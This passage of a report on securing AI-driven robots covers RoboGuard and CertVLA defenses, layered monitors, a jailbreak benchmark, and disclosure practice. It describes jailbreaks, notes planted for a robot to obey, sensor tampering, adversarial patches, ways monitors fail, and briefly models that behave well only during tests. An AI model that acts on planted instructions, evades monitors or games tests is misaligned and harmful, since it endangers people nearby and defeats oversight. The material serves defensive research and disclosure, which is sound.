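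2. As the robot explores, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A language model reads the map and turns the general rules into specific constraints, such as staying out of the area where a person is standing.
3. RoboGuard translates the robot's proposed plan into a sequence of actions and runs the sequence through a state machine that represents the constraints. If the machine finishes in an acceptable state, the plan goes ahead.
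4. If it does not, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the constraints.

The model that writes the constraints never sees the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly. The designers did not need a particular jailbreak prompt to choose this part of the design, because it follows from a pattern. An attacker can get a planner to do almost anything, so the check should not take input from the attacker.

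Ravichandran and colleagues say the correction follows the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the algorithm in their paper can only keep the whole plan or fall back on the safety constraints.

They also prove that the last two steps always enforce the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover whether the constraints are right. In the kitchen example, RoboGuard would stop the flood only if its language model had written a constraint about the tap. The failures in the team's tests were of this kind. Some scenes required the model to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

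The team tested RoboGuard in simulation on seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR study. They worded each task ten ways and tried each wording in three settings, which gave 210 tests for each attack.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, developed on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
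| RoboPAIR, developed on the guarded robot | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the robot's map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to RoboGuard's constraints | Not applicable | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not block any of the ten harmless tasks. The last four rows are adaptive attacks, and the rate roughly doubles from the first of them to the last. The increase is about six tests in 210, so some of it may be chance.

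On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. A result of 0 out of 35 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. In one of these trials, the planner was told to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because its map contained no people, then added a constraint as soon as the robot found someone, so a single check at the start would have missed the danger.

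The team's results also show why retesting matters. In one set of simulations, 4.3% of attacks got past the complete system. When the team stopped the constraint-writing model from reasoning step by step, the figure rose to 12.8%. When they also increased the randomness of the model's output, it reached 25.7%. A manufacturer could make either change to save time or money without altering any safety rule.

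RoboGuard did far worse in RoboJailBench, where RoboPAIR often succeeded despite it and rewording was no less effective. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Yeke and colleagues used a different planner and still images, whereas RoboGuard's designers tested it with a map of the surroundings and on seven tasks they already knew. The gap is still a reason not to assume that the 2.3% figure holds in general.

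RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If an attacker tampers with the sensors so that the robot records a plugged sink as unplugged, a correct check will still approve an action that causes a flood. Liu and colleagues call this a "predictive safety illusion" and recommend that robots track where each fact about their surroundings came from and compare facts across sensors. Replacing the map with a world model, which predicts how actions will change the surroundings, does not remove the problem. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) covers attacks on world models that serve as safety checkers.

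### Safeguards at several points

Since any single check can fail, researchers have proposed combining several. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, an article in the journal *Science Robotics*, call for layered safeguards that take account of a robot's surroundings. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) sets out the layers they propose:

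- explicit rules in the standing instructions that the AI model receives
- safety checks at several stages between the request and the movement
- training data that includes information about when an action is safe

The pattern behind these proposals is that an action's danger depends on what is nearby. All five of RoboGuard's designers are among the article's authors, so the article is not an independent endorsement of their approach.

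The evidence for written rules is mixed. In *CAPSafe*, general safety guidelines helped only proprietary models, while examples of safe plans helped consistently. The safety prompt in RoboJailBench worked against some attacks but did little against rewording. Robot makers can easily add rules to a prompt, but they should not rely on them alone.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how checks at different stages could fit together. A monitoring layer tracks what the robot perceives, plans and does, and estimates the risk. An intervention layer uses those estimates at two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan or ask the user for clarification, and the action gate can change or block a movement just before it reaches the motors.

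The gates catch different problems. Turning a tap is a normal movement, so only the decision gate could stop the kitchen flood. If someone steps in front of the robot as it moves to the sink, the plan may still be fine, so the action gate has to prevent the collision.

Kim and colleagues also show why a robot can't simply stop whenever a check fails. In their example, a robot carries a hot pan as a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule about hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan still in its gripper. They propose that the monitoring layer express the hazard as a minimum distance from the child, such as 1 meter instead of the 0.3 meters needed to avoid a collision. The robot can then slow down, go around the child and put the pan somewhere farther away. A distance is also easy to test, although these figures are illustrations, not measurements.

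The proposal depends on the monitor making different mistakes from the model it monitors. Kim and colleagues warn that this is hard to ensure when both are large AI models, because models from different companies may share training data. RoboGuard's experiments used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. Hiding the user's words from the copy that writes the constraints protects it from being manipulated by them, but doesn't prevent mistakes that both copies make.

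A large model may also be too slow to review a plan while the robot is moving. Kim and colleagues suggest having the action gate make the robot more cautious until the review is finished. They argue for a design but report no experiments, so their paper does not establish the claim in its title that modular guardrails are *necessary*.

### A guarantee without a list of attacks

RoboGuard's measured rates apply to the attacks somebody tried. A *certified defense* instead comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built one for VLA models against misleading images, such as a printed patch on a table or a pattern on an object.

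The limit is on size. The attacker can show the robot anything at all, as long as it forms one connected region that fits inside a square of a set width in the camera image. CertVLA then works as follows:

1. It has a set of masks, each of which blanks out a fixed part of the image. Together the masks overlap enough that at least one will completely hide any patch within the limit.
2. It applies one mask and records the movements that the VLA model proposes.
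3. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set in turn, and checks that the proposed movements stay nearly the same.
4. If they do, the robot carries out the movements from the second step. If they do not, CertVLA starts again with a different first mask.

The proof depends on the third step. One of the added masks must have hidden the patch, so the attacker had no influence on the movements the model proposed with that mask in place. The movements the robot carries out are close to those. This remains true even if the attacker knows exactly how CertVLA works or moves the patch between decisions.

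Lu and colleagues express the test for a complete run as a single score:

$$S=\max_q\ \min_i\ \max_j\ z_{q,i,j}$$

Here $z_{q,i,j}$ measures how much the proposed movements change at decision $q$ when CertVLA adds mask $j$ to mask $i$, relative to the normal change for that pair. The formula takes the largest value over the added masks $j$, then the smallest of those over the first masks $i$, then the largest of those over the decisions $q$ in the run. CertVLA certifies the run if $S$ is no higher than a fixed tolerance.

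The team set the tolerance by recording ordinary runs with no attack. A defender can therefore build CertVLA using only the pattern-level finding that small patches can control VLA models, without an example of a patch.

In simulation, four VLA models with CertVLA completed an average of 84% to 94% of their tasks under patch attacks. The share of runs that were both successful and certified ranged from 62% to 94%. In a much smaller physical trial, a robot arm completed 9 of 10 tasks without an attack, 4 with a patch in view, and 6 with the patch and CertVLA. Only 3 of those 6 were certified.

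The guarantee is narrower than it may sound, and it is expensive:

- It covers one patch of limited size. A small sticker could be within the limit from across the table and exceed it once the camera on the robot's wrist moves closer.
- It guarantees movements close to those the model would choose with the patch hidden. Those movements might still fail at the task or hurt someone.
- When no first mask passes, the robot still moves, using an uncertified fallback. An attacker might not be able to corrupt a certified movement but could try to prevent certification.
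- The team chose a tolerance that allows up to half of attack-free runs to go uncertified.
- With a grid of 8 by 8 masks, CertVLA needs at least 66 predictions to certify one decision, and could need more than 4,000 in the worst case.
- Protection against larger patches requires more masks or larger ones. Both the success rate and the certified rate fell as the team increased the protected size.

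Lu and colleagues still needed attacks to measure how often the robot finished its tasks. They used patches and textures from earlier published research, some of it their own.

### The case for releasing the attack

A defender who knows only the attack family will tend to test a new defense with examples it already handles and miss the failures an adaptive attack would look for. Ravichandran and colleagues needed the RoboPAIR program itself to run the adaptive tests on RoboGuard, because a list of old jailbreak prompts could not have changed in response to the guardrail. Attack-generating code is thus the most useful level of detail for testing a defense, but it also stays useful to attackers the longest.

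Other researchers need the attack to check a defender's results. Yeke and colleagues could test RoboGuard against RoboPAIR because both were publicly available. If the RoboPAIR team had kept its program private, readers would have had little evidence of how well RoboGuard works beyond its designers' own figures.

Lent and colleagues add that attackers have a strong incentive to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy responding to incidents and maintaining systems. They cite a report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. They also reject *security through obscurity*, the practice of relying on secrecy for protection, because secrets are hard to keep and can make people feel safer than they are.

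They recommend releasing proof-of-concept code only "when appropriate". If the code seems too dangerous to release, they suggest researchers ask whether to publish the finding at all.

The argument about time is now weaker for ordinary jailbreaks, because defenders can use AI agents like those in *Jailbreak Foundry* to rebuild an attack from a paper. Rapid7's figure can also support withholding code, since attackers who move within a day can use any code released with the disclosure. The Cyentia Institute found that organizations did not fix their systems sooner when exploit code came out early.

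The argument is much stronger for images calculated to mislead a particular VLA model. A robot company can write its own versions of the sink prank in an afternoon, but it may not have anyone who can calculate such an image. Defenders most need operational detail for these images, but they are also among the cases where withholding it best protects the public, because its release would help attackers most.

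### Vetted access, independent evaluators and private tests

Lent and colleagues argue for getting code to defenders, which does not require giving it to everyone. Under *vetted access*, a researcher shares the attack only with people who meet set conditions. Those people can do adaptive testing if they receive the attack program and not just its past outputs.

Failure-First's conditions for access to the attacks themselves exclude small robot manufacturers, which may have the fewest people to spare for rebuilding an attack from its pattern. Wider access would help these companies but would also create more copies of the attacks that could leak.

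An independent evaluator can avoid some of this by keeping the attack program and testing each manufacturer's robot with it. The manufacturer receives the attack's success rate and a description of what failed, and customers get a result independent of the seller. But the manufacturer can't run the program, so it may have to wait for the evaluator to retest the robot after every software update. If an evaluation takes weeks, engineers will be tempted to skip the retest.

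Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers can train a model on public test prompts, or tune its answers to score well with a public grader, without making it any safer against other attacks. A private test set makes this harder, but it does not replace adaptive attacks, because its prompts stay the same regardless of the guardrail being tested.

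### What MLCommons publishes and keeps private

MLCommons, a membership organization that develops AI benchmarks, released its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark tests chatbots rather than robots, but it gives a detailed example of pattern-level reporting by a large group. Maple and colleagues gave 264 harmful requests to eight openly available language models, first plainly and then in versions altered by known jailbreak methods. On average, 11.08% of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses to the altered versions.

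| Material | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of 17 jailbreak mechanisms in eight categories | Which attacks the team used, their prompts and templates, and the code |
| Harmful requests | The set of about 12,000 from which the team chose | The versions altered by the attacks |
| Grading | The scoring rules, the stages of grading and the measured error rates | The grading models, their prompts and their decision thresholds |
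| Results | An overall grade for each model, its change under attack, and averages across models for each type of harm and attack | Each model's results for each type of harm or attack |

In the public results, role-play and template attacks led to unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each did so less than 15% of the time, so a developer could reasonably work on role-play first. But these figures are averages, so they would not reveal an unusual weakness in a particular developer's model.

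MLCommons says it withholds the attacks because they could help people misuse the models and because developers could tune their models to them. The second reason is more convincing, since all the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and a determined attacker could find many of them elsewhere. Developers could still train on the original requests, which come from a public set that MLCommons plans to replace with a private one.

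Another reason it withholds each model's detailed results is that it cannot yet give reliable margins of error for them. Maple and colleagues tested the automated grader on human-labeled responses. The grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

Those figures do not fit the main results. With that many false alarms, the grader should have labeled more than a third of all responses unsafe, but the benchmark reports only 18.65% under attack. The grader must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labeled sample, perhaps because the sample contained more responses that were hard to judge. Readers can spot this discrepancy in the public figures, but they would probably need the private records to find the cause.

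Oddly, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognized the attacks or failed to understand them, or the grader may have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

Outsiders also depend on MLCommons to report its own mistakes, as it did when one of the eight models under test had helped to generate one of the attacks. This overlap may have made that model look more vulnerable than it is. Maple and colleagues noticed it only after running the tests, and calculate that it did not affect the model's grade.

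MLCommons keeps the full evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. The only such review it has reported so far was by one of its member organizations, which examined the attack programs. This is better than no review, but a member has a stake in the benchmark's reputation. An auditor from outside MLCommons could also check the grading records and find out why the error rates and the results are inconsistent.

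## Who should be told when there is no patch?

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company makes the vulnerable part and knows how to fix it. But many weaknesses in embodied AI are in a model that several companies use, and some may have no complete fix. A researcher who finds such a weakness has to decide what to tell the robot's maker, the model's provider, the organization that runs the robot and the people who work beside it.

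### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds that a robot that shelves books in a library will obey a note taped to the cover of a returned book. Under coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher reports the problem privately to the maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.
2. The two agree on a publication date. The standard practice allows up to 90 days for a patch, according to The Decoder, a period popularized by Google's Project Zero.
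3. The maker writes and tests a repair. If other companies' products have the same fault, the researcher or a coordinator tells those companies too.
4. The maker sends the repair to owners.
5. The researcher publishes the finding, and the maker publishes an advisory that tells owners what to install.

The coordinator is often CERT/CC, a center at the Software Engineering Institute. It has accepted reports and arranged fixes among affected companies since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

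If the maker does nothing by the agreed date, the researcher can publish. This deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, but it can't speed up a repair that nobody knows how to make.

The process assumes that the maker can be identified, that a repair is possible, and that the public is better off once the finding is published. All three assumptions can be false for the library robot.

The robot may carry one company's name but run a second company's model, further trained by a third. The researcher may not know who supplied the model. Even the RoboPAIR team, which notified three manufacturers, could not be sure which model the Go2 used. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can release a better version but cannot replace the copies already in use.

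A repair is also harder to define for a model than for ordinary software, where an engineer can add a missing password check and confirm that the old exploit no longer works. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, notes that machine-learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. If retraining cuts the share of notes that the library robot obeys from 60% to 5%, the maker and the researcher could reasonably disagree about whether the problem is fixed.

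Some weaknesses come from what the robot is built to do. The maker can't remove a robot's ability to step forward on command, and a guardrail that checks whether somebody is standing in its way can also fail.

Publishing a weakness after it has been patched tells owners why they should install the patch. If there is no patch, attackers and owners learn of the weakness at the same time, and owners benefit only if they can do something about it. The library could have a librarian check the covers of returned books, but a family with an unreliable household robot might only be able to switch it off.

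Keeping a flaw secret does not guarantee extra time either. The Decoder describes a Linux flaw for which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had negotiated a five-day disclosure delay so that distributors could prepare patches together. Others independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

### UniPwn and the maker that stopped replying

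Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree robots that could spread from one machine to another. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Makris and Finisterre contact Unitree privately. |
| July | After exchanges that make little progress, Unitree stops replying. In the same month, Makris posts some of the operational detail on social media. |
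| September 20 | The researchers disclose the vulnerability, which is still present in Unitree's robots. |
| September 29 | Unitree says it has completed most of the fixes and will send them out "in the near future". |

Even if the researchers first contacted Unitree on the last day of May, the company had 112 days before the September disclosure, more than the usual 90. The July post came at most three months after first contact, so part of what an attacker needed was public well before the September disclosure.

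The researchers published a proof of concept that only restarts the robot, which shows that the flaw is real without giving readers a finished tool for spying or sabotage. The code is still operational detail, and Makris acknowledged that an attacker could use the same weakness to do much more.

Makris says he and his fellow researcher went public because contact with Unitree had broken down and because he had had bad experiences with the company over an earlier flaw in a different robot dog. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, also says that Unitree has ignored disclosures and repeated attempts to reach it. He had no part in publishing UniPwn, but he has written a paper on humanoid robots with both researchers, so his support is not fully independent. Unitree had not answered the reporter's questions when the article appeared, and the account of the failed exchange comes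 from the researchers.

Makris and Finisterre also tried to warn an operator, Nottinghamshire Police in the United Kingdom, which had begun testing a Go2. Makris says the force ignored them, and that they would otherwise have told it about the flaw before going public. Their message may never have reached anyone who understood it. Organizations that run robots need a public address for security reports as much as manufacturers do.

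Unitree issued its statement nine days after publication, which suggests that publicity helped, although Unitree said it had begun work as soon as it learned of the concerns. The dates alone are not enough to establish what prompted the fixes.

Operators could reduce their risk without waiting for those fixes. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to turn off Bluetooth. Operators could have followed that advice in May without knowing how the exploit worked, although an attacker could learn where to look from the Bluetooth advice alone.

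UniPwn fits the basic assumptions of coordinated disclosure fairly well. One company made the vulnerable software and could fix it, and owners would benefit from knowing about the fix. The process failed because the company stopped replying.

Suppose Makris and Finisterre had instead found a jailbreak for the language model in the Go2. Unitree could have added a guardrail, but it might have needed the provider to retrain the model. Neither company could have promised that the next rewording of the jailbreak would fail, so even a quick and helpful reply would not have led to a complete fix.

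### An early case for telling users

*Securing AI*, an early 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from those in ordinary software. The report predates the wide use of chatbots. The last column compares each difference with later evidence.

| Difference | CSET's explanation | How well it fits robots now |
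|---|---|---|
| Patching may be harder. | Patches often close only part of the hole, and they can be expensive or reduce performance. | Well. The guardrail in the RedVLA tests left many attacks working and made the robot worse at normal tasks. |
| Many systems may be inherently vulnerable. | Vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch them, as with old software that has lost support. | Well, especially for robots that run downloaded copies of a model. |
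| A vulnerability can be specific to one user. | Systems adapt to their users, so two copies of the same base model may behave differently. | Partly. Buyers do train models further, but *FLARE-AI* notes that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers. |
| Proof-of-concept exploits are less useful in practice. | They are brittle and often fail outside the laboratory. | Poorly for jailbreaks. RoboPAIR worked in all 35 attempts on a commercial robot dog. |

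CSET expected fixes to be slower and less complete, and users to bear more of the responsibility. It therefore advised researchers to inform users and their security managers as well as vendors, and to put more effort into *mitigations*, which reduce the danger without removing the weakness. Moving a robot away from a public entrance is a mitigation.

This is still good advice for a factory that employs safety engineers, but it is much less useful for a household, where the user may never have changed the robot's default password. The maker has to turn the finding into an instruction that such a person can follow.

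CSET also wanted disclosures to include exploits more often, because users might need them to test whether their own tailored system was vulnerable. That need remains, but publishing exploits has become riskier as attacks have become more reliable. An independent evaluator can run the exploit for the user without publishing it.

### Will the vendor accept the report?

A vendor has to accept a report before it can repair anything. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. It found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The study covers companies that sell models, AI applications and development tools, so it is better evidence about model providers than about robot makers.

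The table matches families of attack on robots with the closest categories in the vendors' policies. Each number is how many times the policies mention the category as accepted or excluded.

| Attack family | Closest category | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Instructions hidden in the environment | Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Misleading images | Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
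| Backdoors planted in training | Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Conventional flaws | Authorization | 8 | 0 |

The counts are small because most policies do not mention AI vulnerabilities. A company whose policy omits them may still fix them, as the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool, has done. But a researcher can't know in advance how such a company will respond.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and because preventing all of them may be infeasible. The claim about sessions makes some sense for a chatbot, where the person who tricks the model usually reads the answer. It fails for a robot in a shared room, where one person may give the instruction and another get hurt. OpenAI argued that model security problems do not suit reward programs because they are not separate faults that somebody can fix directly.

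Reporting terms also vary. About 40% of the vendors pay for valid reports, while 16% run a formal program without payment. Among the policies that mention AI, 67% offer researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% specify when the vendor will respond, compared with 31%. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, directed reports of AI problems to a separate form or address and did not pay for them.

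Piao and colleagues also found that 48% of model providers addressed AI vulnerabilities in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. They recommend that a company whose product uses another company's model either forward reports to the provider or tell researchers which model it uses. The same rule would help with robots. A robot maker that keeps its supplier secret should at least pass the report on to that supplier.

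A year later, in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading AI developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Researchers must be admitted to either company's program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't publish their findings without the company's consent, and Anthropic's terms apply even after it has resolved the problem.

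Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model is more open, though it doesn't pay for reports. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. A jailbreak that makes a robot hit someone would not clearly fall under either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, so a robotics researcher could find that the best channels do not apply.

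Some reporting channels may also produce no useful response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gave for reports in its own policy, describing a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and both authors are campaigning for a new system.

Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be partly right about robots. A provider can probably quickly train a model to recognize a known style of role-play, but that won't help with an ordinary instruction that is dangerous only because a person is in the way.

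Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements with vendors that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work at a high level once there is a fix or a set period has passed. The time limit is essential for a weakness with no patch, because researchers who had to wait for a fix might never be able to report their findings.

### Coordinators and shared channels

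A researcher who finds a weakness in a shared model might have to identify and persuade a dozen companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do this work. It would grade reports against a common standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited delay before publication. This would prevent one company from burying a finding that also affected its competitors' products.

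Parts of such a system exist. The FLARE-AI tool, which researchers from several American universities released in July, sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

A coordinator also needs a definition of a valid report. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the term *flaw* for any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This is wider than the usual definition of a vulnerability, which requires damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Obeying notes found in books would count as a flaw in the library robot, because nobody designed it to take instructions from them.

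A robot that steps forward when told to is harder to classify. It does what its designers intended, so the maker could reject the report even under the wider definition. The researcher's case would be stronger if the maker had stated that the robot must not move toward a person within its reach. Clear statements of intended use would therefore help with disclosure as well as design.

Another proposal concerns incidents rather than research findings. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange drafted by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), organizations could use the exchange to confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehavior by AI agents and near misses, and the alliance would analyze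 the reports and notify others. A warehouse whose robot obeyed a stranger but hurt nobody might have a useful near miss to report. The exchange was only a draft in August, and it's unclear how much people outside the alliance would learn from its confidential reports.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark uses a disclosure approach that does not depend on a patch. Maple and colleagues point out that a benchmark compares many systems instead of reporting one defect, and that nobody can centrally patch open-weight models. Besides publishing overall results and restricting the attacks to authorized reviewers, they recommend telling developers in general terms how a model fails and which safety property is affected.

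MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by the worst realistic harm it could cause, not the typical harm. It sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working group members and outside experts before publication.

In those consultations, child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would also help organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give margins of error. Robotics researchers could ask workplace-safety inspectors and emergency services whether test findings would help them, since they may be able to act on a finding that no engineer can fix.

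### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to most products that connect to a device or network, including many robots. It excludes some products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers' reporting duties began on September 11, 2026.

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk.

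A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A successful laboratory test does not meet that condition, so a researcher's report does not by itself trigger the 24-hour deadline. A separate duty covers severe incidents that affect a product's security.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition seems broad enough to include some jailbreaks and hidden instructions, but it does not mention AI models. A manufacturer could argue that a robot following an ordinary instruction has no flaw. Until regulators or courts settle the question, researchers should not assume that a weakness in an AI model will trigger a legal duty to report.

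*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews policies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and concludes that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks from embodied AI. It recommends mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. Robey also led the RoboPAIR study.

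Liability could make companies less willing to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer may avoid documenting a risk because the record could help injured people prove negligence. A researcher can weaken this incentive by keeping a dated copy of the notice, because a record then exists even if the company doesn't reply.

### What to put in each notice

The library robot's maker needs the exact inputs to reproduce the fault, but a librarian doesn't. The table sets out a reasonable division.

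| Recipient | What the notice should contain | Operational detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Affected models and software versions, the attack family, its cause and conditions, the number of attempts and successes, the worst result observed, possible mitigations and a proposed publication date | Yes, through a secure channel |
| Model provider | The model version if known, the same pattern and measurements, what the model's output made the robot do, and other products known to use the model | Only what is needed to reproduce the model's part of the failure |
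| Operator | Whether its robots are affected, the warning signs, what to change now, what the change will cost in lost functions, and when to expect an update | Usually none |
| People near the robot | What it might do unexpectedly, how far away to stay, how to stop it and whom to tell | None |

The notice to the model provider should anticipate vendors' reasons for rejecting reports. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors excluded AI problems with too little demonstrated impact, and five excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce reliably. A provider is therefore more likely to see the importance of a notice that opens with "In 14 of 20 trials, text on a book cover made the robot leave its route and block a fire exit" than of one that opens with "The model ignored its instructions."

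The researcher should also ask the robot's maker to identify the model provider or forward the notice. If the maker does not answer, the researcher can approach CERT/CC and any operators known to use the robot. The researcher should tell operators before publication if they can reduce the danger without learning the details of the attack. Telling more people increases the chance of a leak, so the notice to operators should focus on the mitigation.

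For the library, the operator's notice might read: "The shelving robot may act on text attached to returned books. Have staff check the covers before loading its cart, and use the robot only when the building is closed. There is no complete fix yet. We will send new advice by Friday." Calling the robot "secure" after these changes would be misleading, because staff could miss a note.

A sign beside the robot should be shorter: "This robot may change direction without warning. Stay two meters away. Press the red button to stop it, then tell the front desk." The sign doesn't need to mention the language model. Visitors need a stop button within reach, and if the robot doesn't have one, the library should keep it away from them.

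## How can a researcher decide how much to publish?

Failure-First has proposed two methods for deciding how much of an attack on a robot to publish. The older method uses four judgments to place each attack family in one of three tiers. The newer one scores each finding with a formula.

Both respond to what Failure-First calls the *disclosure paradox*. Researchers usually justify disclosure by arguing that it helps defenders more than attackers. But in the project's collection, the attack families that could do the most physical harm are the hardest for text-based graders to detect, because the instructions look ordinary. By this argument, publishing such an attack gives attackers a tested method and defenders almost nothing they can use.

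Defenders can still limit the harm from these attacks, even if they can't spot them by reading the instructions. The same report recommends force limits and monitoring of the robot's workspace, and describes both as available with current technology. A factory manager could set a force limit after reading only the pattern. The paradox is therefore a good reason to withhold tested inputs, but not the pattern.

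### Four factors and three tiers

The older method asks a researcher to judge four things:

- *Severity* is the worst physical harm the attack could do in the most dangerous plausible setting. An instruction that is harmless while a robot handles foam blocks could be fatal if the same robot operates a hydraulic press.
- *Reproducibility* is how easily an attacker could repeat the attack, given the skill, money and access it requires.
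- *Defensibility* is whether a defense exists, even if nobody has installed it yet.
- *Asymmetry* is whether publication would help attackers or defenders more.

Failure-First applied these factors to 13 of its attack families.

| Tier | What to publish | Families |
|---|---|---|
| 1: high concern | The pattern only | Ordinary instructions that are dangerous in context, long plans that drift toward harm, and attacks that carry over from one kind of robot to another |
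| 2: moderate concern | The finding, with advice on defense | Attacks through the model's software tools, models that behave well only during tests, and harmful tasks split into harmless-looking actions |
| 3: lower concern | Whatever academic papers normally include | Seven others, including ambiguous instructions and altered surroundings |

Failure-First gives no rule for turning the four judgments into a tier, but its ratings suggest that the tier depends mostly on severity and defensibility. All seven families in tier 3 have medium severity, and the six in tiers 1 and 2 have high severity. Among those six, families with "very low" defensibility are usually in tier 1 and those with "low" defensibility in tier 2. This rule predicts the tier of 12 of the 13 families. The exception is models that behave well only during tests, a failure that is hard for an attacker to reproduce.

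Small differences in judgment can therefore change the recommendation. The same report rates the defensibility of harmless-looking action sequences, the family that includes Blindfold, as "very low" in one table and "low" in another. The first rating would point to tier 1, but the report places the family in tier 2. Failure-First justifies the lower tier by noting that the Blindfold paper was already public, and accepts that different analysts could reach different conclusions.

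Asymmetry is the hardest factor to judge because it depends on what attackers already know. Failure-First considers the strongest case against withholding, which is that AI will keep advancing, attackers will find the weaknesses themselves, and defenders need public knowledge to keep up. It treats this argument as persuasive for weaknesses that any robotics engineer might think of within ten minutes, such as a robot following an ordinary instruction in a dangerous place. It treats the argument as less persuasive for attacks that depend on how a particular model plans or that require systematic testing on several robots.

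A research team could partly check which kind it has by asking a few engineers who haven't seen the result how they would make the robot fail. If several suggest the same attack, keeping its pattern secret will achieve little. The tiers do not follow this distinction well, because ordinary instructions are the most obvious family of attacks but fall under the strictest tier.

The steps around the tiers are more useful. University ethics boards usually review research on people, so tests on robots may receive no formal review. Failure-First suggests that researchers ask five questions before an experiment:

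1. What could the robot damage, and whom could it hurt?
2. How might somebody misuse the result?
3. Would the result help anyone build a specific defense?
4. Could a simulation, fewer trials or a less dangerous setup answer the same question?
5. Who will receive the findings, and when?

For tier 1 findings, it also recommends a reviewer who is independent of both the research team and the model's provider. The reviewer gives advice but can't veto publication, so a company can't use the review to bury an embarrassing result. The project's task list includes finding two or three such reviewers, so it had apparently not yet put this recommendation into practice.

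### A score for urgency

The newer method asks for five scores from 0 to 5 and combines four of them into a disclosure urgency score, $U$:

$$U=\frac{C\times P\times(1-D/5)}{1+O}$$

- $C$ is physical consequence, from text with no physical effect (0) to life-threatening harm (5).
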